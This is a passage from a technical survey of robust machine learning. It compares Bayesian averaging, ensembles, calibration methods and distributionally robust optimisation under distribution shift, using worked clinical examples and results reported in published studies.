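| Prior mean of 50% | 10% | B | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.130 |
| Radius of 0.2 | 50% | A | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Radius of 0.4 | 10% | B | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.130 |
| Missing third group | 0% | B | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

In the table, the radius that is too large adds more to the loss than the one that is too small (0.075 compared with 0.025). This would change if the target could be more extreme. With a target made up entirely of group 2, the small radius would add 0.15.

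A wrong prior can do the same damage as a wrong radius, but it is easier to correct if target cases become available. After 4 group 2 patients among 20 target cases, a Bayesian whose prior mean is 50% will choose A unless the prior counts for at least 40 cases. The uniform prior used earlier counts for only two, so the decision didn't depend much on it. Before any target cases arrive, the choice depends entirely on the prior mean, and changing it from 39% to 41% reverses the choice. A DRO user can also reduce the radius when target data arrive, but the basic method has no rule for doing so.

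Omitting a group is potentially the most harmful mistake, because the min-max calculation doesn't limit the loss on that group. If clinicians can recognise the new patients, a few unlabelled target cases may reveal the omission. The chance that 20 random target cases include no one from the missing group is about one in a million if the group makes up half of the target patients, but 36% if it makes up only 5%.

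## Does Bayesian averaging stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs?

In the straight-line regression and the scanner example, Bayesian uncertainty grew for inputs unlike the training data. Neural networks are a harder test, because nobody can compute their posterior exactly and their predictions depend nonlinearly on many weights.

### Ensembles in an early comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several computationally practical ways to estimate uncertainty. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior over the weights. Dropout switches off random parts of a network and averages the resulting predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks (ten in this study) trained from different random starting points. Temperature scaling keeps a single network and divides its output scores by a number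 chosen on held-out training data.

The tests on photographs used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. In the advertising data, the researchers replaced categories at random. A quarter of the corrupted data sets had a calibration error above the value in the table.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (larger photographs) | Clicks on adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
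| Ordinary network | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.275 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network wider did not have the same effect. But every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't mean good calibration on shifted data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

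The more explicitly Bayesian methods had mixed results. Variational inference over all the weights was the most robust method on handwritten digits, but it was hard to get working on larger problems. The mixed results may have been due to poor approximations of the posterior, in which case a more accurate approximation should do better.

### A nearly exact posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested Bayesian averaging on unfamiliar inputs using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method simulates a particle sliding over a surface whose shape depends on the posterior, and records its position at intervals. In the long run, these positions are samples from the true posterior.

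For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step used the whole training set. The full run needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The experiment was meant to show how true Bayesian averaging behaves and was not proposed as a practical method.

On ordinary test images, the Bayesian average was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks. It was also slightly better than the ensemble at using low confidence to detect images from a different data set. Its ranking score for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.88 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.85 for the ensemble and 0.99 for a specialised detector. But on corrupted versions of familiar images, it was the worst of the methods tested.

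A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), set out to explain why a Bayesian network that had beaten ordinary training by more than 5 percentage points on familiar images did worse on unfamiliar ones. On the most heavily pixelated images, which people could still recognise, the Bayesian network scored 44% and ordinary training scored 69%.

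The confidence of Bayesian averaging didn't make up for its lost accuracy. At the strongest corruption level, its average log-likelihood, which scores the probabilities given to the correct answers, was slightly worse than that of ordinary training. A smaller Bayesian network had better log-likelihood and calibration than ordinary training, averaged over the corruptions. But it was much worse than an ensemble under strong corruption, and worse than ordinary training on heavily pixelated images.

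### Pixels that are always black

In MNIST, a standard data set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image, with a value of zero. The network multiplies the weights for those pixels by zero, so these weights don't affect how well it fits the data. If the prior treats each weight as independent, the posterior for a corner weight is the same as its prior, however many training images there are. The coefficient for the new scanner kept its prior for the same reason.

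Ordinary training looks for the most probable weights. When the corner pixels are black in the training images, a normal prior centred on zero makes zero the most probable value for their weights, so the corners don't affect the network's predictions even when they are no longer black. The Bayesian average includes networks with random corner weights, so noise in the corners does affect its predictions.

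Suppose 100 corner pixels each take the value 3 in a corrupted image, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, as in the experiments on digits. Together, these pixels add a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1\times3\times\sqrt{100}=3$ to a neuron's input. Suppose the input would be 1 without them, and the neuron outputs its input if positive and zero if not. After ordinary training, the output is still 1. With Bayesian averaging, the output is zero in 37% of the sampled networks and averages 1.76 across all of them. The errors don't cancel, so the later layers receive a distorted signal.

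Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression, the average prediction equals that of ordinary training with the same prior, so an unfamiliar input only widens the uncertainty. The result doesn't carry over to networks with nonlinear layers.

The problem is more general than black pixels. If two pixels are equal in every training image, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. The posterior for the difference then equals the prior, and any corruption that makes the pixels unequal lets this difference affect the prediction. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, have this problem if all the patches in the training images satisfy the same linear relation, such as two pixels being equal.

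To test the explanation, the researchers added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This noise hurt the Bayesian network badly but barely affected the ordinarily trained one. Noise along the 50 directions with the most variation affected both about equally.

The mechanism also explains why cruder approximations can be more robust. On digits with random noise, nearly exact sampling was 43.2% accurate, a simple form of variational inference 62.5%, and ordinary training 70.6%. An ensemble averages ordinary networks, which have small weights in the directions that the data leave undetermined. Part of its advantage therefore comes from departing from the posterior, so the success of ensembles is weak evidence for Bayesian averaging itself.

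### Priors that ignore unused directions

A different prior can reduce the problem. Izmailov and colleagues propose giving the first-layer weights the prior

$$w\sim N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha s^2+\varepsilon$. If the inputs never vary in that direction, the weights are almost certain to be close to zero.

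This prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy on digits with random noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10, it made the Bayesian network about as well calibrated as an ensemble across the corruptions. But on photographs with altered contrast, the network did worse than one trained in the ordinary way.

The prior also did little to improve accuracy on brighter or foggier digits. Adding a constant to every pixel changes a convolutional filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights. With 25 independent weights and a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for each, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The brightness test raised pixel values by 1.44 on average, so it typically changed the output by about 0.72. A second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero, greatly improved accuracy on bright and foggy digits but not on noisy ones.

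Sharpening the whole posterior is less effective. Izmailov and colleagues raised it to the power 100, which reduces the standard deviation of the corner weights from 0.1 to 0.01. This helped with some kinds of noise but hurt on other corruptions, and it did not significantly improve performance on average.

Each repair relies on an assumption about the shift. The covariance prior treats variation that was absent in training as irrelevant, which is reasonable for the corners of an image. This would be dangerous in the scanner example, because the prior would keep the scanner's coefficient close to zero and remove the warning about new-scanner patients.

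Bayesian averaging can also fail when an input that varied in training becomes misleading. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit in the training data but not in the target data. The covariance prior lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% because it allowed large weights on those pixels.

### When no model in the family is right

In the black-pixel example, the family of models contains a good solution, and ordinary training finds it. The posterior fails because it remains too wide in some directions. Under misspecification, no model in the family matches the true distribution, and the posterior can become too narrow.

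Suppose 35% of patients have sepsis, but the only two models available put the risk at 20% and at 60%. They start with equal weights. After 100 patients, 35 of them with sepsis, the posterior favours the 20% model by about 740 to 1, because that model is closer to the true rate. The Bayesian prediction is therefore close to 20%, although weights of 0.625 and 0.375 would have given exactly 35%.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, traces this to what the posterior optimises. Let $\rho$ be any set of weights on the models, $L(\theta)$ the expected log loss of a single model, and $\mathrm{CE}(\rho)$ the expected log loss of the averaged prediction. Then

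$$\mathrm{CE}(\rho)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}[L(\theta)]-\mathbb V(\rho)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}[L(\theta)],$$

where $\mathbb V(\rho)$ measures how much the models' predictions differ. With enough data, the Bayesian posterior usually minimises the expression on the right, which means putting all the weight on the single best model. Masegosa proposes minimising an estimate of the middle expression, which rewards disagreement between models. In the sepsis example, with unlimited data, this puts a weight of 0.29 on the 60% model and predicts a risk of 32%.

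Misspecification doesn't always make the posterior concentrate, though. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a counterexample in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In about half of the data points, the input and the outcome are both exactly zero. In the rest, the input is random and the outcome is zero plus noise. The candidate curves include the best one, a flat line at zero, but the models assume the same amount of noise everywhere. As the sample grows, the posterior moves to ever more complicated curves, which predict badly.

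Their remedy reduces the influence of the data:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^\eta.$$

Setting $\eta=1$ gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting $\eta=0$ leaves the posterior at the prior. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses $\eta$ from the data. In one experiment with 100 cases, it chose about 0.4, so the data counted as much as 40 cases would in ordinary updating. SafeBayes clearly beat ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and did about as well when the model was right.

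The two remedies have different goals, which is why their advice on concentration seems to conflict. Masegosa wants the averaged prediction to have a low log loss and blames concentration for poor predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen want a low squared error, and their SafeBayes encourages concentration around the best model. They say that ordinary Bayes is fine for log loss in their example, so a user has to know which loss matters before choosing a remedy. Neither remedy would help with black pixels, because the training data carry no information about the weights on those pixels and so have no influence to adjust. The robust posteriors and ambiguity sets discussed earlier are another response to misspecification.

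Both analyses assume that the target has the same distribution as the training data. A shift can greatly increase the error caused by misspecification. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. With many cases, the fitted line approaches $y=x-\tfrac16$, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. At $x=3$ it predicts 2.83, while the true value is 9. With 10,000 cases, a known noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at that point is only about 0.009. This is larger than in the middle of the data but still far too small, because the posterior contains only straight lines.

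### A prior that changes with the new input

Slavutsky and Blei let the prior depend on the input that needs a prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, their prior is

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:n},x^*)\;\propto\prod_{x\in\{x_1,\dots,x_n,x^*\}}p(0\mid x,\theta)\,p(1\mid x,\theta).$$

The product $p(0)\,p(1)$ is largest when both probabilities are one half. Parameters that imply a 90% risk for the new patient get a factor of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for parameters that imply 50%. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases at each input, one with each outcome. Real outcomes can outweigh the imaginary ones for familiar inputs, but there is less real evidence for unfamiliar inputs, so the prediction stays closer to even odds.

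Taken literally, this prior would be very strong, equivalent to adding two imaginary cases for every real one. But in their experiments, Slavutsky and Blei multiply the term that contains the prior by a weight between 0.001 and 0.01.

Distance from the training data is not always a good guide to uncertainty. If the training patients are all close to the boundary between low and high risk, a model may do well on extreme cases too. If they are all extreme, predictions near the boundary will be poor. Slavutsky and Blei therefore train a network to choose a suitable posterior for each new input, using simulated shifts:

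1. Draw many small samples from the training data, some to train on and others to play the role of a shifted target.
2. Fit the posterior for each simulated target.
3. Penalise differences in performance between the simulations.

Small samples differ from the full data by chance, so at least one will resemble any target that contains only familiar kinds of input if enough are drawn. But this can take many samples. If group 2 makes up 10% of the training data and each sample contains 20 patients, only about 1 in 2,400 samples has a group 2 share of 40% or more. Slavutsky and Blei drew 10 to 30 samples at each training step. Like reweighting, resampling can't produce new kinds of patient.

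They compared the method with three others designed to become less certain far from the training data. In an artificial regression problem, its typical error was 0.068, against 0.081 for the best of the three. In a classification problem with the middle range of inputs missing from training, it matched the best alternative's accuracy of 90% and reduced the calibration error from 0.018 to 0.011.

The method was also the most accurate in six tests with real images, and its error was the lowest or comparable to the lowest in three regression tests. However, the real-data tests measured accuracy rather than calibration. In the tests with corrupted photographs, 10% of the training images were also corrupted, so the shift was not entirely new. The comparison also left out deep ensembles, the strongest method in the study by Ovadia and colleagues.

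### Large pretrained networks

Nearly exact sampling took so much compute for a 20-layer network that it is infeasible for a large language model. The practical methods start with a trained network and add uncertainty afterwards, often only to the last layer.

The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, narrow in directions where small changes would worsen the fit and wide elsewhere. *Laplace Redux* (2021) applied it to existing networks on five data sets from the WILDS collection, including tumour images from new hospitals. The Laplace approximation was significantly better calibrated than the original networks and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling, especially on the shifted data. This is encouraging because the shifts came from real data and the method doesn't require retraining the network.

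Results are less encouraging for methods that are Bayesian only in the last layer. Ovadia and colleagues found that two such methods gave more confident wrong answers than an ordinary network on unfamiliar text. The last layer receives only the features that the earlier layers compute, so if those layers turn an unfamiliar input into familiar-looking features, a Bayesian last layer will treat it as familiar. Slavutsky and Blei's method has the same limitation because it also puts its uncertainty in the last layer of a pretrained network.

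Simpler methods than a Bayesian last layer can sometimes give calibrated predictions. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) describe a version of the Bayesian last layer that requires training two additional networks and averaging over random samples. Their alternative trains the last layer more slowly than the rest of the network and adds no parameters, and they report that it outperforms leading calibration methods.

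The networks in all these tests are tiny compared with current language models. The text model that Ovadia and colleagues used had a single recurrent layer of size 32. Pretraining on vast amounts of text makes fewer inputs unfamiliar, but the data still leave some directions undetermined. The size of the Bayesian benefit in small networks is therefore a poor guide to its size in a language model.

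### Deciding when to ask for help

Calibrated confidence lets a hospital decide case by case whether to rely on a model. Suppose one error is as bad as five reviews by a doctor, and doctors make no mistakes. The hospital should then ask for a review whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. Suppose the model is 95% confident for 800 patients and 60% confident for 200. Without reviews, a calibrated model makes $40+80=120$ errors. Reviewing the 200 uncertain cases leaves 40 errors, and the reviews are as bad as another 40, so the total is equivalent to 80 errors.

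A worst-case point prediction doesn't give the hospital this choice. A guarantee that the average error rate is at most 25% may help the hospital decide whether to use the model, but it doesn't identify the 200 patients who need a doctor. The difference comes from the form of the prediction as much as from the Bayesian method, since Liu and Ziebart's min-max classifier also becomes less confident where training data are scarce.

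The benefit disappears if the model is overconfident about those 200 patients. If it is 90% confident but still right only 60% of the time, the hospital reviews nobody and has 120 errors again. Ovadia and colleagues found similar overconfidence when they trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even for the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

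Covariate shift doesn't always have this effect. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove that confidence stays as well calibrated as it was in training exactly when, among cases with the same confidence, the average true probability of each outcome is the same in the training and target distributions. Suppose a model predicts a 70% risk for equal numbers of younger patients, whose true risk is 80%, and older patients, whose true risk is 60%. This prediction is calibrated in training because the average true risk is 70%. If 90% of such patients in the target distribution are older, the average falls to 62%. If both groups had a true risk of 70%, changing the mix would not affect calibration.

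Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training penalty that uses target inputs without their outcomes. The penalty relies on estimates of the true probabilities, which the network learns from training outcomes. These estimates are least reliable for unfamiliar inputs, and they are wrong if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. In either case, the hospital needs some outcomes from its own patients to check whether predictions made with 90% confidence are still right nine times out of ten.

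## Does worst-case training protect neural networks?

Group DRO protects a small group by giving it more weight when the model does badly on it. But a large neural network can fit every training example. It then does well on every group in the training data, although it may still do badly on new cases.

Suppose a network's average training loss is 0.001 on group 1 and 0.002 on group 2. The average over the two groups is 0.0015 and the maximum is 0.002. Both are so close to zero that further training with either ERM or group DRO will not change the network much. If the network memorised the group 2 cases instead of learning what they have in common, changing the group weights at this point won't correct that.

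### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem in three tasks, starting from pretrained networks. The first was the task with waterbirds and landbirds. In another, the network predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In the third, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a network can learn to rely on those words. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have a second sentence that contains such a word but follows from the first.

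With the usual settings, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of every training group correctly. The researchers then tried two kinds of strong regularisation: a penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size on large parameters, and early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all the examples. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new cases.

| Task and regularisation | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
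|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, usual | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Birds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Birds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour, usual | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Hair colour, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Hair colour, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Sentences, usual | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Sentences, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

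A strongly regularised network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on the bird task, ERM classified 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between accuracy on training examples and on new ones, so group DRO's good results on small training groups carried over to new examples.

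Strong regularisation made ERM worse on the smallest groups, so comparing the two methods at the same settings exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% for birds, from 47.8% to 88.9% for hair colour and from 66.4% to 77.7% for sentences. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points, respectively.

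The models still generalised less well to small groups. In the bird task with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The paper's correction for group size, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. In the hair colour task, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point.

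### Why different weights can lead to the same model

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why group DRO needs this regularisation. They consider every method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. These methods include group DRO, DRO over divergence balls, and ERM, which keeps the weights equal.

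In a small example, a linear model has three coefficients, all starting at zero, and is trained on two cases with inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, both with outcome 1. With squared loss, every training step adds some multiple of each input to the coefficients. The second and third coefficients therefore stay equal, and the only such model that fits both cases is $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. Giving the second case ten times as much weight changes how quickly training reaches this model, but not where it ends. Other models, such as $(1,1,0)$, also fit both cases, but no choice of weights leads to them from this starting point.

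Zhai and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear model with squared loss if no training input is a combination of the others and the training loss falls to zero. When they trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all ended with the same coefficients.

For neural networks, the result is approximate and needs more conditions. The network must be fully connected and very wide, the learning rate must be small, and the weights on the examples must converge to positive values. The difference between the network's predictions and those of one trained by ERM then shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power $-1/4$, so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound. With a penalty on the parameters, the weights can matter only if the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. If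 the training loss stays below $\varepsilon$, the predictions of a very wide network differ from those of ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

In classification, the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the coefficients keep growing. But in linear models, the boundary between the classes still approaches the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training case, however the training cases are weighted. Suppose a model diagnoses sepsis from one measurement, and the highest value among healthy patients is 3 while the lowest among patients with sepsis is 5. The boundary will approach 4, even if the patient at 5 counts ten times as much as the others.

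The theory agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, which found large gains when regularisation prevented a perfect fit. But the theory describes extremely wide networks after very long training, and ordinary networks may behave differently. In the bird task, group DRO beat ERM by 17 points on the worst group even with the usual settings. Zhai and colleagues concede that early stopping can make existing methods better than ERM on some easy tasks, but they cite large comparisons on real applications in which it usually didn't.

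To get around the problem, they suggest more training data or a better pretrained network, which would change what the model can learn and where training starts. They also suggest changing the loss so that small groups get larger margins, or using one that falls more slowly for correct predictions, so that the weights still affect the final boundary.

### Throwing data away

Removing examples can help where reweighting them doesn't. In the sepsis example, suppose the two highest values among healthy patients are 3 and 1. Removing the patient at 3 moves the boundary from 4 to 3, which no positive weight on that patient could do in the long run. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves, for a model of data with heavy-tailed noise, that cutting all groups to the same size can lower the worst-group error of a largest-margin classifier. With heavy tails, a large group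 contains more extreme cases, and these can determine the boundary.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with two simple alternatives. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws equally often from each group. The comparison used the three tasks above and a fourth, recognising toxic comments. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

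| Task | ERM | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| Hair colour | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Sentences | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| Toxic comments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Subsampling discarded about 95% of the bird images, keeping 224, yet it had the highest score on that task. Its lead over group DRO was within the margin of error. Excluding the sentence task, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling also took about a seventh as long to train.

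The sentence task is the clear exception. Words such as "never" appear in only about 7% of the pairs, so a network must also learn other features. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for such a mild problem. Subsampling leaves about 9,100 of the 206,000 pairs, whereas group DRO keeps them all. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern, with fixed group weights doing slightly worse than ERM on this task.

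ERM did much better in these experiments than in the earlier ones. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings for each method and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Group DRO then beat ERM on the bird task by 1.6 points, down from 27.7 in the earlier comparison. Tuning ERM more carefully may therefore have produced much of the original gain on that task.

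This tuning requires group labels on the held-out data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, group DRO's average score across the four tasks fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%. ERM with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy scored 73.5%. In these tasks, using group labels only to choose settings therefore worked better than using them only for training. This helps where labels are expensive, because the held-out data are usually a small part of the total.

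They also found that without strong regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 points for reweighting, but by only 1.5 points for subsampling. One would expect this from the theory of Zhai and colleagues, since subsampling changes which examples the network has to fit.

### Weights on individual examples

Some of DRO's disappointing results may come from how people train the models. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, point out that most DRO methods use simple gradient steps, while the most successful methods for training neural networks adapt the step size for each parameter. Their optimiser, ALSO, uses adaptive steps and gives more weight to examples or groups with high losses. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the weight from concentrating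 on a few examples or groups.

ALSO was tested with a separate weight for each example on 14 tabular data sets, many of which had a rare outcome or a shift between training and test data. It did better than ordinary adaptive training on all 14 and had the best average result of all the methods on 11. The gains were mostly small. In the eight tasks that involved predicting a number, the typical error fell by 0.1% to 2.3%. An older DRO method, DRAGO, did worse than ordinary training on 13 of the 14 data sets, so the choice of training algorithm matters a great deal.

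These scores are averages over the test data, so they don't show whether ALSO protects small groups. An image experiment by Feoktistov and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They merged ten kinds of image into two classes and removed most of one class from the training data, but kept the test data balanced. ALSO did better than the other methods, especially when one class was at least 30 times as common as the other in training. The researchers caution that weighting groups is unlikely to help if the groups are arbitrary.

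### Tabular foundation models

Newer pretrained networks can still do badly on small groups. TabPFN, the type of network that Helli and colleagues extended with a prior on shift, predicts new cases directly from a table of labelled examples. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested TabPFN's third version on simulated data with four groups. When two of the groups made up 90% of the examples, its accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% on the worst group.

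TabPFN predicts by a kind of weighted vote among the labelled examples, with more weight on those it treats as similar to the new case. In the simulation, a typical case from a small group gave only 23% of this weight to examples from its own group. Kim and colleagues use group DRO to change the weights, without needing group labels:

1. Within each outcome class, cluster the training cases by the network's internal description of them, and treat each cluster as a group.
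2. Run group DRO over these estimated groups, changing only the small part of the network that adjusts the weights in the vote. This part has 8,320 of the network's 53 million parameters.
3. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on the worst estimated group in held-out data.

For small groups in the simulation, this raised the weight on a case's own group from 23% to 56%. The method also worked well on five real data sets covering topics such as income, bank marketing and loan defaults. Each group there combines an outcome with a yes-or-no attribute. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five data sets. TabICL is a similar pretrained network.

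| Method | Uses true group labels | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | No | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| TabPFN | No | 73.8 | 47.9 |
| TabPFN, ordinary further training | No | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| TabPFN, DRO with the smallest Pearson ball | No | 73.2 | 47.2 |
| TabPFN, DRO with the largest Pearson ball | No | 69.4 | 37.1 |
| TabPFN, group DRO on estimated groups | No | 79.3 | 72.6 |
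| TabPFN, group DRO | Yes | 79.3 | 73.7 |
| Ordinary neural network, group DRO | Yes | 76.5 | 71.8 |
| TabICL with balanced examples | Yes | 80.1 | 72.0 |

The rows for Pearson balls and for group DRO on estimated groups are especially informative because both methods change the same parameters of the same network. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 25 points, while Pearson balls, which reweight individual cases, lowered it, and larger balls lowered it more. This matches the running example, where DRO led to model B only if it reweighted whole groups.

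The last row supports the case for simple balancing. Giving TabICL the same number of labelled examples from each group, with no further training, produced nearly the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO.

The averages in the table give every group equal weight, so they don't show how accuracy changed on the original mix. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 40% to 70% on a group with 5% of the cases and lowers it from 95% to 85% on the rest. The equal-weight average rises from 67.5% to 77.5%, but accuracy on the original mix falls from 92% to 84%.

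Using estimated groups can also reduce worst-group accuracy. On census data from Massachusetts, group DRO lowered it from 77.0% to 70.9% with estimated groups but raised it to 79.3% with the true groups. When a model trained in Massachusetts was used in Michigan, estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%, while true groups raised it to 76.4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the clusters didn't match the groups in the Michigan test. On the five data sets in the table, worst-group accuracy also fell from 72.6% with two clusters per outcome to 61.4% with eight.

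So the large gains from group DRO are well established only when the training groups correspond to the groups that matter in the target, regularisation or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, and the goal is accuracy on the worst group. None of these experiments shows that group DRO protects against a new group or an unexpected Y|X shift.

### Adversarial training and other shifts

Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst small change to each input, does protect it against such changes. Mądry and colleagues reported that it raised a large network's accuracy on small photographs under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, so without an attack the network makes more than twice as many errors as one trained normally.

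The protection carries over to some other shifts but not all. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made image classifiers more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. Noise changes neighbouring pixels in different ways, as many adversarial changes do. Fog changes large areas of an image together, so it may do more harm to a network that has learned to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns.

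Training against several kinds of change can widen the protection. Feoktistov and colleagues treated each kind of attack as a group and used ALSO to give more weight to the attacks that caused the most errors. On handwritten digits, this gave higher average accuracy across the attacks than choosing attacks at random. The test used the same kinds of attack as the training, so it doesn't show how the network would handle a new kind.

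An older comparison, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), also found no method that worked for every shift. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 image models with 19 methods. Pretraining and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, often helped most, but the best method varied between data sets and shifts. This fits Zhai and colleagues' argument that the training examples and the model's starting point matter more than the weights given to the examples.

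### Language models

Group DRO can also help to choose the training data for a language model. Xie and colleagues (2023) did this in *DoReMi*, where the groups are sources of text such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model on the usual mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, giving more weight to sources on which its loss is furthest above the reference model's.
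3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on a mix that follows the average weights from the second stage.

Some kinds of text are hard for any model to predict. Comparing a model's losses with those of a reference model accounts for this, as regret does.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mix for a model with 8 billion. The larger model's average accuracy on later tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the standard mix, and it reached the standard model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. The difficulty with reweighting is probably less serious here, because a language model that sees most of its training text only once or a few times can't fit all of it perfectly. But the gain is in average performance, so it is evidence that group DRO can find a good data mix, not that it protects against a shift.

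Training on human preferences is closer to the original purpose of group DRO, because groups of people can want different answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh et al., 2024) trained language models on opinion surveys from several countries and gave more weight to the groups whose preferences the model predicted worst. Compared with ordinary preference training, this improved results for the worst-off groups and reduced the differences between groups.
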